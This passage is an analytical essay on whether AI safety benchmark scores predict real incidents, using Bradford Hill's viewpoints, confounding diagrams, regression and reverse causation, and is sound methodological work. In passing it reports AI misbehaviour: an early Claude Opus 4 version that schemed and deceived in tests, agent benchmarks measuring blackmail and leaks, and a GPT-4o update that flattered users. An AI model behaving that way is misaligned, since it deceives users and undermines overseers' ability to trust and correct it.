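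Rothman and Greenland reject specificity as a general rule but accept it where a causal hypothesis predicts a link with one outcome and none with another. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) notes that hidden confounding can produce associations between an exposure and outcomes it does not affect. Its formal method therefore starts from an assumption about the true causal links, whereas Hill compared the observed associations.

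### Temporality

A cause has to come before its effect, the only one of Hill's viewpoints that Rothman and Greenland call inarguable. Hill thought it mattered most for diseases that develop slowly, where a peculiar diet might cause the illness or result from its early stages.

A model must have the property that a risk score measures before the harm occurs, but researchers can measure that property afterwards. Doll and Hill asked patients about their smoking after the patients had fallen ill. Researchers could likewise run a new benchmark on a 2024 model and compare the result with incidents from that year, provided the developer had not changed the model since. If the developer had retrained it because of those incidents, the benchmark would measure a different system.

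If an assistant acquired a flaw before an incident, that order alone is weak evidence that the flaw caused the incident, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. The flaw did not cause any incidents that happened before the assistant acquired it, but it may have caused later ones.

### Gradient

Lung-cancer deaths rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, and Hill thought this added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers died of the disease more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died of it more often than heavy smokers, the causal explanation would have had to be much more complicated.

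A confounder can produce an equally smooth gradient. Suppose that incidents depend only on whether the company watches accounts for abuse. With monitoring there are 2 incidents per million conversations and without it there are 12, whatever the assistant's misbehaviour rate. If companies with worse-scoring assistants are less likely to monitor accounts, and people use all the assistants equally, the figures might be:

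| Misbehaviour rate (high means dangerous) | Share of assistants without monitoring | Incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 10% | 3 |
| 5% to 10% | 30% | 5 |
| 10% to 20% | 60% | 8 |
| Over 20% | 90% | 11 |

The incident rate rises with each step in the risk score, although readiness to comply has caused no harm. The rate in the worst group is 3.7 times the rate in the best, which gives an E-value of 6.8. Even so, a lack of monitoring is enough to produce the whole ratio, because it is nine times as common in the worst group as in the best and multiplies the incident rate by six.

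Rothman and Greenland give the example of Down syndrome, where the risk rises with each place in the birth order. This happens because mothers are older when they have later children and the risk rises with the mother's age, not because birth order causes the syndrome.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real cause because it shows no gradient. Doctors once gave pregnant women the hormone DES, which caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. The risk rose in a single jump rather than steadily with dose. Rothman and Greenland suggest that every dose may have been high enough for the full effect.

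A threshold could easily arise with AI assistants. Suppose a fraudster rewords a request up to 100 times until the assistant helps. If it complies with a share q of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the fraudster's chance of success is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰.

This is 10% when q is 0.1%, 63% when q is 1%, and over 99% when q is 5%. Bringing the misbehaviour rate down to 0.1% would therefore stop nine fraudsters in ten, but researchers comparing assistants with rates of 5%, 10% and 20% would find almost the same amount of fraud with each and might conclude that refusals don't matter. Real attempts are not independent, because an assistant that refuses a request will often refuse a reworded version too, but the curve would still flatten as q rises.

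Among people who ask only once, harm would rise in proportion to q. Before looking at the data, researchers therefore need to state who they think is causing the harm and what shape of curve that implies. The observed curve is evidence against their hypothesis only if they predicted a different shape.

### Plausibility

Hill refused to require that a causal claim be plausible, because plausibility depends on the knowledge of the day. He gave the example of a nineteenth-century essayist who found nothing more ridiculous than the idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship could catch typhus from the vermin on sick people's bodies, though body lice do spread typhus.

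Working out a mechanism is still useful, because it shows what else has to be true. For refusals in a test to correspond to fewer injuries outside it, compliance has to cause injuries through a chain like this:

1. A real user asks for something harmful.
2. The assistant complies in the finished product, as it did in the test.
3. The answer gives the user something they would not otherwise have had.
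4. The user acts on it.
5. The act injures somebody.

Suppose 10 million conversations include 10,000 harmful requests, and the assistant complies with 10% of them, or 1,000. If a tenth of those answers give the user something new, a tenth of those users act on it, and half of the acts hurt one person each, five people are hurt. Halving the misbehaviour rate would prevent two or three of those injuries. If users could find the same information on the first page of a web search, halving the rate might prevent none.

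The chain also shows which injuries refusals can't prevent. For example, a man might ask an innocent question about a medicine and take the wrong dose on an assistant's advice. A benchmark of harmful requests has no obvious connection with such incidents, so including them in the outcome would dilute any real effect.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly links each of 791 measures from AI ethics research to the system attribute it measures, a hazard and a possible harm. One measure, for instance, checks whether a system gives different groups favourable predictions at equal rates. The hazard is an uneven distribution of outputs, and the harm may be that people are refused loans. Setting out these links makes the assumptions visible, but estimating the harm would require data on how often each link holds.

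Plausible arguments are easy to find. Tempest-Walters expects advice that follows policy to lead to better outcomes because policies summarise best practice, and expects well-supported claims to do so because they are more likely to be accurate. Tempest-Walters accepts that these expectations can fail when a policy is out of date or the evidence is incomplete. Both are reasonable, but so was the case that beta carotene prevents cancer, before trials found that supplements increased lung cancer in smokers.

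### Coherence

Coherence means that a causal explanation should not seriously conflict with what people already know about the harm. Hill noted that lung cancer had risen after smoking did and was more common in men, who had smoked more. He also cited the changes that pathologists had seen in smokers' airways. Rothman and Greenland find it hard to distinguish coherence from plausibility, but reviewers can check whether a mechanism could work (plausibility) separately from whether the details of the actual cases fit it (coherence).

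For a risk score, those details are in the conversation logs. If assistants with poor scores have more incidents because they comply more readily, most of the extra incidents should follow answers that a better-scoring assistant would have refused to give. If the extra incidents mainly involve wrong medical advice or invented legal cases, the explanation doesn't fit, however strong the association is. Companies hold most of these logs, so outside researchers can rarely check this.

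Missing information differs from conflicting information. In 1965, arsenic was known to cause skin cancer in people, although nobody had managed to produce the disease with it in any other animal. Hill did not count the lack of animal evidence against the human evidence.

### Experiment

Hill thought the strongest support might come from removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the harm became less frequent. The Welsh nickel refinery made changes in 1923, long before anyone recognised a special hazard. Doll later found no nasal cancer among men who started work there after that year.

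*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves "causal claim" for evidence from randomized trials and treats usage logs and surveys as evidence of association only. This caution is understandable, since omitted variables, reverse causation and selection can all distort such data. But the same rule would have excluded the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, which was established mainly through observational studies.

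Experiments need interpretation too. Rothman and Greenland imagine testing the old theory that swamp gas causes malaria by draining some swamps and leaving others. Malaria would fall near the drained swamps, as expected under the theory, but because draining them also removes the mosquitoes.

A developer that trains its assistant to refuse more may also improve its filters in the same release, and fraudsters may move to a competitor. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions would show whether the new version causes less harm among those users, but not which change was responsible. Testing the effect of readiness to comply would require two versions that differ only in that respect.

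### Analogy

Hill was willing to argue by analogy. Because thalidomide and rubella were known to harm unborn children, he would accept weaker evidence that another drug or virus did too. Rothman and Greenland give analogy almost no weight, because an inventive scientist can find an analogy for anything.

People can use analogy to argue for a risk score, by comparing it to the number of cigarettes a person smokes, or against it, by comparing it to HDL cholesterol. The choice of exposure is also uncertain. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four roles for AI in a study of health. AI may be the exposure, as when a teenager uses a companion chatbot, but it can also be a confounder, a step between a cause and its effect, or something that changes the size of another effect. For example, good AI advice might reduce the mistakes that come from a doctor's inexperience.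 An analogy with smoking covers only AI's role as an exposure.

### A test on drug side effects

Researchers can use data to test whether the viewpoints help identify real causes. In *Attributes for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Observational Databases*, Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues (2014) used British patients' records to calculate measures of five of the viewpoints for pairs of a drug and a medical event, then checked which measures were associated with known side effects.

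Measures of time order had the highest correlations, up to 0.32, followed by measures of strength, up to 0.23. The measures of specificity had correlations below 0.07, but two of them added information that the other measures lacked. Three of the four measures of dose had no correlation. The measures of experiment, based on whether the event returned when the patient took the drug again, added little. Reps and colleagues blame the data for much of this. The records listed doses in different units, and doctors who notice a side effect tend not to prescribe the drug to that patient again.

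*A Supervised Adverse Drug Reaction Signalling Framework Imitating Bradford Hill's Causality Considerations* (Reps, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2016) trained a classifier on 4,249 pairs, using 17 measures based on the same five viewpoints and 10 based on how the database codes medical events. It left out consistency, plausibility, coherence and analogy because a single database generally lacks the necessary information. Training on eight drugs at a time and testing on the ninth gave AUCs between 0.79 and 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the best existing method.

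This is good evidence that the viewpoints contain usable information, although some of the improvement may come from training on labelled examples, which the standard methods didn't use. The result may also be partly circular, because experts often use Hill's viewpoints to decide what counts as a known side effect. AI researchers can't copy the method yet, because they would need a large set of scores and harms for which they already knew whether the relationship was causal.

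### Checklist or aid to judgment

Rothman and Greenland doubt that causal criteria have much value. They argue that, for every viewpoint except temporality, some causal associations fail it and some noncausal ones satisfy it, and that lists are popular because they seem to simplify a complicated problem. They prefer to treat a study as a measurement, estimating the size of the effect and then the size of each error that could have distorted the estimate.

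Hill's defenders reply that this objection applies to a checklist, and that Hill didn't write one. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* observes that people who teach the list offer no method for deciding when to tick a box or how to draw a conclusion from the ticks. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes the viewpoints as characteristics to keep in mind while considering other explanations. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* recommends deciding when each viewpoint applies by counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened under a different exposure. It also warns that some viewpoints may be of little help because they involve many counterfactuals at once.

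The defenders are right about Hill, but Rothman and Greenland are right that using his viewpoints as a checklist is dangerous. In the example where account monitoring explained the whole association, the benchmark would satisfy six of the nine viewpoints, and the conclusion they supported would be false. The association is fairly strong, every study of the same companies would find it, and it has a smooth gradient. The scores could come before the incidents, the mechanism is plausible, and an analogy would be easy to find.

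The list can also mislead people into dismissing a real cause. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* stresses that meeting the viewpoints should raise confidence in a cause, but that Hill did not intend them as grounds for dismissing one. A company could not show that its assistant was harmless by pointing out that nobody had found a dose-response gradient.

Both sides can accept using a viewpoint more narrowly, to help choose between two named explanations. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over why women who took oestrogen had more cancer of the womb lining. Critics suggested that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who found cancers that were already there. If so, the excess should have been greatest among women who had just started taking it. But the association with recent use was the same for long-term and short-term users, so early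 detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases.

A similar test would work for AI. If assistants with poor scores have more reported incidents only because journalists watch them more closely, the excess should be largest for minor incidents, such as insults, which go unreported unless somebody is looking. It should be small for deaths, which are harder to overlook. If the assistants are really more dangerous, they should have more of both.

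The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because a mistake would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fuel they liked to burn at home. By the same reasoning, a modest association could justify checking a poorly scoring model's answers more often, but it would not justify a law setting a minimum refusal rate. The table summarizes how far each viewpoint can help show that readiness to comply causes incidents.

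| Viewpoint | What would support a causal explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | An incident rate many times higher among poor scorers | Good evidence if the ratio is larger than differences in recording could produce; a ratio of 2 is weak |
| Consistency | The same result with different benchmarks and different sources of incidents | Worth little while studies share their data |
| Specificity | Fraud scores that go with fraud but not with unrelated incidents | Helpful if predicted in advance; its absence means little |
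| Temporality | A property that was present before the incidents | Necessary, but weak evidence by itself |
| Gradient | A curve whose shape the researchers predicted | Modest evidence, because confounders produce gradients too |
| Plausibility | Data on each step from a request to an injury | Weak as an argument, useful for deciding what to measure |
| Coherence | Logs showing that the extra incidents followed answers a better scorer would have refused | A good check that few outsiders can make |
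| Experiment | Fewer incidents among users randomly assigned to a version that differs only in how readily it complies | The strongest evidence of the nine |
| Analogy | A similar score that turned out to reflect a cause of harm | A source of ideas and hardly any evidence |

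## Confounding by use, capability and attention

Many things besides account monitoring could make a safety score correlate with an incident rate. Assistants differ in how many people use them and for what, how capable they are, and how rich and famous their developers are. Researchers have to write down what they think causes what before they can adjust for these differences.

### The causal diagram

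Take again a benchmark's misbehaviour rate (high means dangerous) as the score and the assistant's readiness to comply as the suspected cause. A plausible diagram contains these arrows:

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| readiness to comply → score | The benchmark counts the harmful requests that the assistant carries out |
| readiness to comply → harm | Some answers help users to hurt people |
| capability → score | A stronger model may see through a disguised request, or complete a harmful task that a weaker one bungles |
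| capability → harm | A stronger model makes fewer mistakes but gives criminals better help |
| capability → amount of use | People prefer assistants that work well |
| developer resources → readiness to comply | Safety training costs money |
| developer resources → capability | So does computing power |
| developer resources → amount of use | Rich companies can advertise and offer free versions |
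| developer resources → press attention | Journalists follow big companies |
| kind of user → readiness to comply | A developer that sells to schools trains its assistant for pupils |
| kind of user → harm | Fraudsters do more damage than pupils |
| amount of use → harm | More conversations give more chances for harm |
| amount of use → press attention | Readers want news about products they use |
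| harm → recorded incidents | An incident needs something to have gone wrong |
| press attention → recorded incidents | Public databases rely on press reports |

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, define a path as a series of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path carries an association and a closed path does not. A path is closed if two of its arrows point at the same variable, unless the researchers adjust for that variable. The path that interests us is

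score ← readiness to comply → harm → recorded incidents.

The other open paths are misleading:

- score ← capability → harm → recorded incidents. Capability affects the score and the damage, however ready the assistant is to comply.
- score ← capability → amount of use → harm → recorded incidents. Stronger models attract more users, who have more incidents between them.
- score ← readiness to comply ← developer resources → amount of use → harm → recorded incidents. A rich developer can pay for both safety training and advertising.
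- score ← readiness to comply ← developer resources → press attention → recorded incidents. Journalists find more of a big company's incidents.
- score ← readiness to comply ← kind of user → harm → recorded incidents. An assistant built for schools refuses more, and pupils would cause few incidents anyway.

The remaining paths combine these links. For example, a capable model may attract many users, and its popularity may attract journalists.

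These paths don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. If rich developers have safer scores and the most press coverage, a real benefit of refusals may not show up in the data. If assistants for schools have safer scores, refusals will look more useful than they are.

If the diagram is right, comparing assistants that are alike in capability, developer resources and kind of user closes all the misleading paths. But the diagram is a set of assumptions, including that variables with no arrow between them don't directly affect each other. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health studies that used such diagrams, and none reported checking its diagram against the data.

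### Two assistants, step by step

Assistant A has a safer score than assistant B and twenty times as many users.

| | A | B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 6 | B |
| Users | 200 million | 10 million | |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.2 | 0.6 | A |
| Share of incidents recorded | half | a tenth | |
| True number of incidents | 80 | 60 | B |
| True incidents per million users | 0.4 | 6 | A |

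Chance is unlikely to explain the threefold difference in recorded rates (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.1). Correcting for unrecorded incidents increases the difference to fifteenfold. But if the shares of incidents recorded for A and B were swapped, the true rates would be 2 for A and 1.2 for B, and B would look safer.

Now suppose 9 million of B's 10 million users are trying to misuse it, compared with 2 million of A's 200 million. The table shows three ways the same 80 and 60 incidents could have come about.

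| Incidents caused by misusers | Rate per million misusers | Rate per million other users | Safer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 of 80; B: 54 of 60 | A: 1; B: 6 | A: 0.4; B: 6 | A |
| A: 13 of 80; B: 60 of 60 | A: 6.5; B: 6.7 | A: 0.3; B: 0 | About equal |
| A: 60 of 80; B: 60 of 60 | A: 30; B: 6.7 | A: 0.1; B: 0 | B |

B has so few other users that finding no incidents among them means little. The totals are identical in all three cases, so no calculation based on them can show which assistant is safer. We would also need to know who was using the assistant in each incident. Even then, we would not know whether the misusers chose B because it complies or because it is free and doesn't ask for a name.

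Real data have the same gaps. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of about 850 million weekly users for ChatGPT in December 2025 and 45 million monthly users for Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Most of the well-known suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Character platforms are popular with teenagers and are designed to agree with users rather than challenge them. A high incident rate on such a platform could therefore come from its users' age, its design or both.

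*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of use and finds that use is rising much faster. This suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling, but the comparison has only three annual data points. The incident index also includes misuse that companies caught, so it can rise just because they look harder. The use index mostly reflects consumer products, although the report is mainly about business products.

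Press attention is even harder to measure. In a study of 296 deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues adjusted for it using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for how much people used deepfake tools. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted in March 2022. However, a deepfake scandal makes people search for the word, so adjusting for searches may remove some of the harm it is meant to reveal. Searches from before each incident would be a better measure.

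### Capability and safety scores

A model's capability can affect its score on a risk metric, how much people use it and how much harm it causes. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmark scores followed capability. They tested 26 chat models, including Llama 3 and others that are now long out of date, on twelve capability benchmarks. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into a single capability score using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models (71% in this case). They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

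| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
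| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so the ETHICS score measured capability about as well as a capability benchmark did. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions that supplied enough information to answer them and −0.37 for questions that did not. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability, and they used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

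As with BBQ accuracy, if high ETHICS scores correlated with fewer accidents, it might be only because stronger models make fewer mistakes. High scores could also correlate with a higher incident count, because stronger models have more users.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether more capable AI agents scored as safer depended on the benchmark. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by averaging two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they tested 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though this change may be due to chance.

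The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among the original models and 0.34 among 41 models, whereas all three of Ren and colleagues' jailbreak correlations were negative. The attacks and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But researchers can't assume that a relationship between capability and safety from 2024 still holds for the models they are studying.

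Models of similar capability also differed widely in safety. Among the more capable ones, the share of decisions that avoided blackmail and leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, a model's developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leak ranking, and more than half in the jailbreak ranking. Safety scores therefore contain information beyond capability, but some of it may be about the developer.

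The best evidence for a safety property separate from capability came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks. With capability held constant, safer AgentHarm scores correlated with resistance to jailbreaks at 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.97). However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, not harm in real use. Two models also had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would have included zero.

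AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the safest score of 18 models, although its GPQA score, a measure of scientific knowledge, was the second lowest. It may have refused the tasks, failed at them or both. A model that is safe only because it fails could become dangerous as it improves, even if it refuses just as often.

### Does harm follow capability?

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to identify how AI causes harm, then classified a random sample of 200. The conclusion is based on reading cases such as Starbucks's use of scheduling software that constantly changed workers' shifts, and Chicago's use of a gunfire detector that led to so many police dispatches that officers answered emergency calls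 more slowly.

These cases are a good argument against regulating only the most powerful models, but they are weak evidence about the correlation because the records come from press reports and there are no figures for how much the models were used. Outsiders often can't tell which model was involved. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Hoffmann also notes that policymakers often use training compute as a proxy for capability.

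Two strong but opposite effects can also produce a weak overall correlation. Suppose replacing a weak model with a strong one cuts accidents from 8 to 4 per million conversations but raises harmful misuse from 2 to 6. The total stays at 10, so capability has no correlation with total harm. Researchers should therefore analyse accidents and misuse separately.

### Stratification, matching and regression

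*Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* describes the aim of adjusting for confounders as obtaining groups that, within each level of the confounders, would have the same average risk if they had the same exposure. For AI, this means comparing assistants that would have equal incident rates if they were equally ready to comply.

Stratification groups assistants with similar confounders into strata, compares good and poor scorers within each stratum, and averages the results. A stratum is usable only if it contains both good and poor scorers. If we split 40 assistants by capability, developer resources, kind of user and release date, with only two levels of each, we get 16 strata with an average of 2.5 assistants each, so many strata will lack good scorers, poor scorers or both.

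Matching pairs each poor scorer with a similar good scorer and drops assistants without a match. When there are many confounders, researchers can instead match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that an assistant with given characteristics would be a poor scorer. Neither method works if all the poor scorers are small, cheap models and all the good scorers are large, expensive ones.

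Regression fits an equation to all the assistants at once, for example

log(expected incidents) = log(amount of use) + a + b × readiness to comply + c × capability + d × developer resources + e × kind of user.

The rate ratio for a one-unit increase in readiness to comply, with the other factors held constant, is exp(b) (not written e^b, because e is also a coefficient). Regression can give an answer even when no two assistants are alike, but only by assuming that the equation has the right shape. If capability reduces harm up to a point and then increases it, the equation above will adjust for capability incorrectly.

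Regression doesn't create information either. If the other factors explain a share R² of the variation in readiness to comply, n assistants provide only about as much information about b as

n × (1 − R²)

assistants in which the factors are unrelated. With 40 assistants and an R² of 0.8, that is 8. Similarities between models from one developer reduce the number further. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by treating their 53 models as 31 families when they calculated confidence intervals. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* warns that no method can properly solve the problem of sparse data.

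Wang and colleagues' audit shows that a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger.

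Adjustment also fails if researchers measure the confounder badly. Suppose capability correlates at 0.8 with both a safety score and the incident rate, and nothing else links them. The score and the incident rate will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation after adjusting for capability is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)),

where 1 is the score, 2 the incident rate and 3 capability. With a perfect measure of capability, this is zero. If the measure has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with the other two fall to 0.67, and the adjusted correlation is 0.35. With 40 independent models, that would be statistically significant, although the score has no connection with harm except through capability. *Dangers of residual confounding* gives this explanation for why cognitive ability, social background and education remain associated in pairs after adjustment for the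 third.

### Adjusting for consequences

Adjusting for everything in the data can make the answer worse. Smoking in pregnancy increases the risk that a baby will die around the time of birth, yet *The Problem of Confounding* notes that smoking seems to protect babies once researchers adjust for birth weight. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* explains that smoking is the likely reason a smoker's baby is small, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous.

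The same thing would happen if researchers studied only assistants that a regulator had investigated. The regulator would have investigated some because they comply with harmful requests, and others because of a different fault, such as losing customers' money. An investigated assistant with a safe score probably has the other fault. If that fault causes more incidents than compliance does, the assistants with safe scores will appear more dangerous.

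Adjusting for a step between cause and effect can also hide real harm. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* gives the example of studies that adjust for diabetes when estimating how obesity affects death rates. Obesity causes diabetes, so the adjustment leaves out some of the deaths the researchers want to count. Similarly, if fraudsters choose assistant B because it complies, their frauds are part of the harm that its readiness to comply causes, and adjusting for the kind of user would leave them out.

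The causal diagram has an arrow from kind of user to readiness to comply, but here the arrow runs the other way. Both arrows can be right if they refer to different times. A developer trains an assistant for the customers it expects, and the finished assistant then attracts particular users. Researchers should adjust for the expected customers but not for the users attracted by the assistant's behaviour. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the formal rule that no variable in the adjustment set may be a descendant of the exposure, meaning something the exposure affects directly or through other variables.

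The number of harmful answers users received and the number of accounts the company banned would both break this rule. The amount of use might too, if people prefer an assistant that rarely refuses. Dividing by use is still right for estimating harm per conversation, but it leaves out any extra harm that comes from the assistant's popularity.

These mistakes are common. In a review cited by *Not always towards the null*, about 7 in 10 studies with several risk factors had adjusted each factor for all the others.

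### Comparing versions of one product

Researchers can avoid much of this confounding by comparing two versions of the same assistant instead of comparing A with B. The two versions share a developer, a brand and many of their users, and journalists probably follow both about equally closely. If the new version has a safer score and fewer incidents per conversation, the developer's wealth and fame are unlikely to explain the difference.

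Capability remains a confounder because a new version is usually more capable as well as safer on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even among models from the same developer, so researchers can't predict the direction of the bias. The company may have improved its filters or account monitoring at the same time. New features can attract new kinds of user, and a scandal can make journalists interested in a type of incident they used to ignore. Negative controls can reveal some of this confounding.

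Mengesha and colleagues point out that the date of a conversation doesn't always identify which version of ChatGPT was involved, because users could choose a model other than the default. Comparing the old and new versions over the same months removes differences due to timing. But if users choose the version, those who stay with the old one may be those who liked how readily it complied.

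## Reverse causation and scores that change the outcome

A confounder influences the score and the incidents separately, but scores and incidents can also influence each other. An incident may lower a company's grade, and a low grade may prompt the company to prevent the next incident. Four mechanisms of this kind can create, hide or reverse an association between a risk score and harm.

### Incidents that change the score

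In reverse causation, the arrow runs from the incidents to the score:

incident → score

Suppose 20 AI companies are equally dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of a scandal in any year. Four have one in 2025. In December, a reviewer gives those four a D for safety and the others a B. The grades perfectly separate the companies that had scandals in 2025 from the rest, with an AUC of 1. In 2026 every company again has a 20% chance, so the grades don't help predict which companies will have scandals that year.

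Marking a company down for a scandal may still be right. If scandals come from lasting carelessness, the four companies will have more of them in 2026. But the reviewer used the 2025 scandals to set the grades, so only the 2026 scandals can show that the grades predict anything.

Incidents also lead developers to write new tests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had no specific test for this before the release and said it would add one. A developer that writes a test after a failure usually tries to fix the failure too, so its next model may score well on the problem where the company has the worst record. Reverse causation would then link good scores to more past incidents, the opposite of what happens with the grades.

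Hospital data show how much reverse causation can flatter a score. The software company Epic sells American hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, where high means danger. The first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis:

early sepsis → doctor's suspicion → antibiotics → score

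Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked this version on 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors began testing for or treating sepsis, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

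Having less data about each patient early on could explain some of the fall. But a redesigned version passed the same kind of check at four health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed signs of recognising the illness. A score can therefore give real warning, but researchers can only tell whether it does if they know exactly when each score and each event occurred.

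### Bad scores that trigger safeguards

A score can also change the harm it is supposed to predict:

score → safeguard → harm

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and software flags the 1,000 with the worst scores. An output fails if it costs a customer money. Without intervention, 20% of the flagged outputs and 3% of the others would fail. Human reviewers catch 90% of the failures among the outputs they check.

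| Who checks what | Failures among 1,000 flagged outputs | Failures among 9,000 unflagged outputs | Total failures | AUC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks anything | 200 (20%) | 270 (3%) | 470 | 0.67 |
| Reviewers check flagged outputs | 20 (2%) | 270 (3%) | 290 | 0.48 |
| Reviewers check all outputs | 20 (2%) | 27 (0.3%) | 47 | 0.66 |

Without review, flagged outputs fail almost seven times as often as the others. When reviewers use the score to choose which outputs to check, total failures fall from 470 to 290. But flagged outputs then fail less often than the others, which makes the score look inverted. If reviewers caught 85% of the failures among flagged outputs instead of 90%, both groups would fail 3% of the time and the score would look worthless.

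In medicine, where this problem is well known, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warn that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve patients' outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

But the AUC can also fall when using the metric makes outcomes worse. Suppose the company used to review every output and now saves money by reviewing only the flagged ones. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.48, almost the same drop as before, but failures rise from 47 to 290. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a simple model that divides patients into two groups. If doctors use the model to treat only the high-risk group, a falling AUC means it helped if they previously treated nobody and did harm if they previously treated everybody.

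They also show that if a model's predictions are well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on them, the model was useless for deciding whom to treat, because the outcomes did not change. In the example, a score that gives flagged outputs a 20% chance of failing should become inaccurate once reviewers start work.

### Systems that nobody releases

A developer may decide not to release a system that scores badly enough, and that system then has no public incidents. In 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of the model Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in tests. Anthropic released a later version, so public records can't show how much harm the early one would have done.

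Holding back the worst systems narrows the range of scores that researchers can observe. If r is the correlation between score and harm among all the systems that companies build, and u is the standard deviation of scores among released systems divided by the standard deviation among all of them, then the correlation among released systems is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The formula assumes that release depends only on the score, and that the relation between score and harm is linear with even scatter. If r is 0.6 and selection halves the spread of scores, the observed correlation is 0.35. A study would then need about 62 systems instead of 20 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation.

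Companies also consider other things before a release, which adds a second arrow:

score → release ← monitoring → harm

Suppose companies build equal numbers of four kinds of assistant. The table below gives the incidents per million conversations each kind would have if companies released it.

| | Company monitors accounts for abuse | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Good score | 2 | 5 |
| Poor score | 4 | 10 |

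If companies released every assistant, the poor scorers would average 7 and the good scorers 3.5, a rate ratio of 2. But if companies release a poor scorer only when they monitor accounts, the released poor scorers have unusually good safeguards, so their rate is 4 and the ratio falls to 1.1. Comparing only monitored assistants gives the correct ratio of 2, but this works only if researchers know why each company released its assistant.

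### People who see the score

People may change their behaviour after seeing a score even if no rule tells them to:

- score → people's behaviour → harm
- score → people's attention → recorded incidents

If journalists look harder at an assistant that got a poor grade and find 20% of its incidents instead of 10%, its recorded incident rate doubles even if it causes no more harm.

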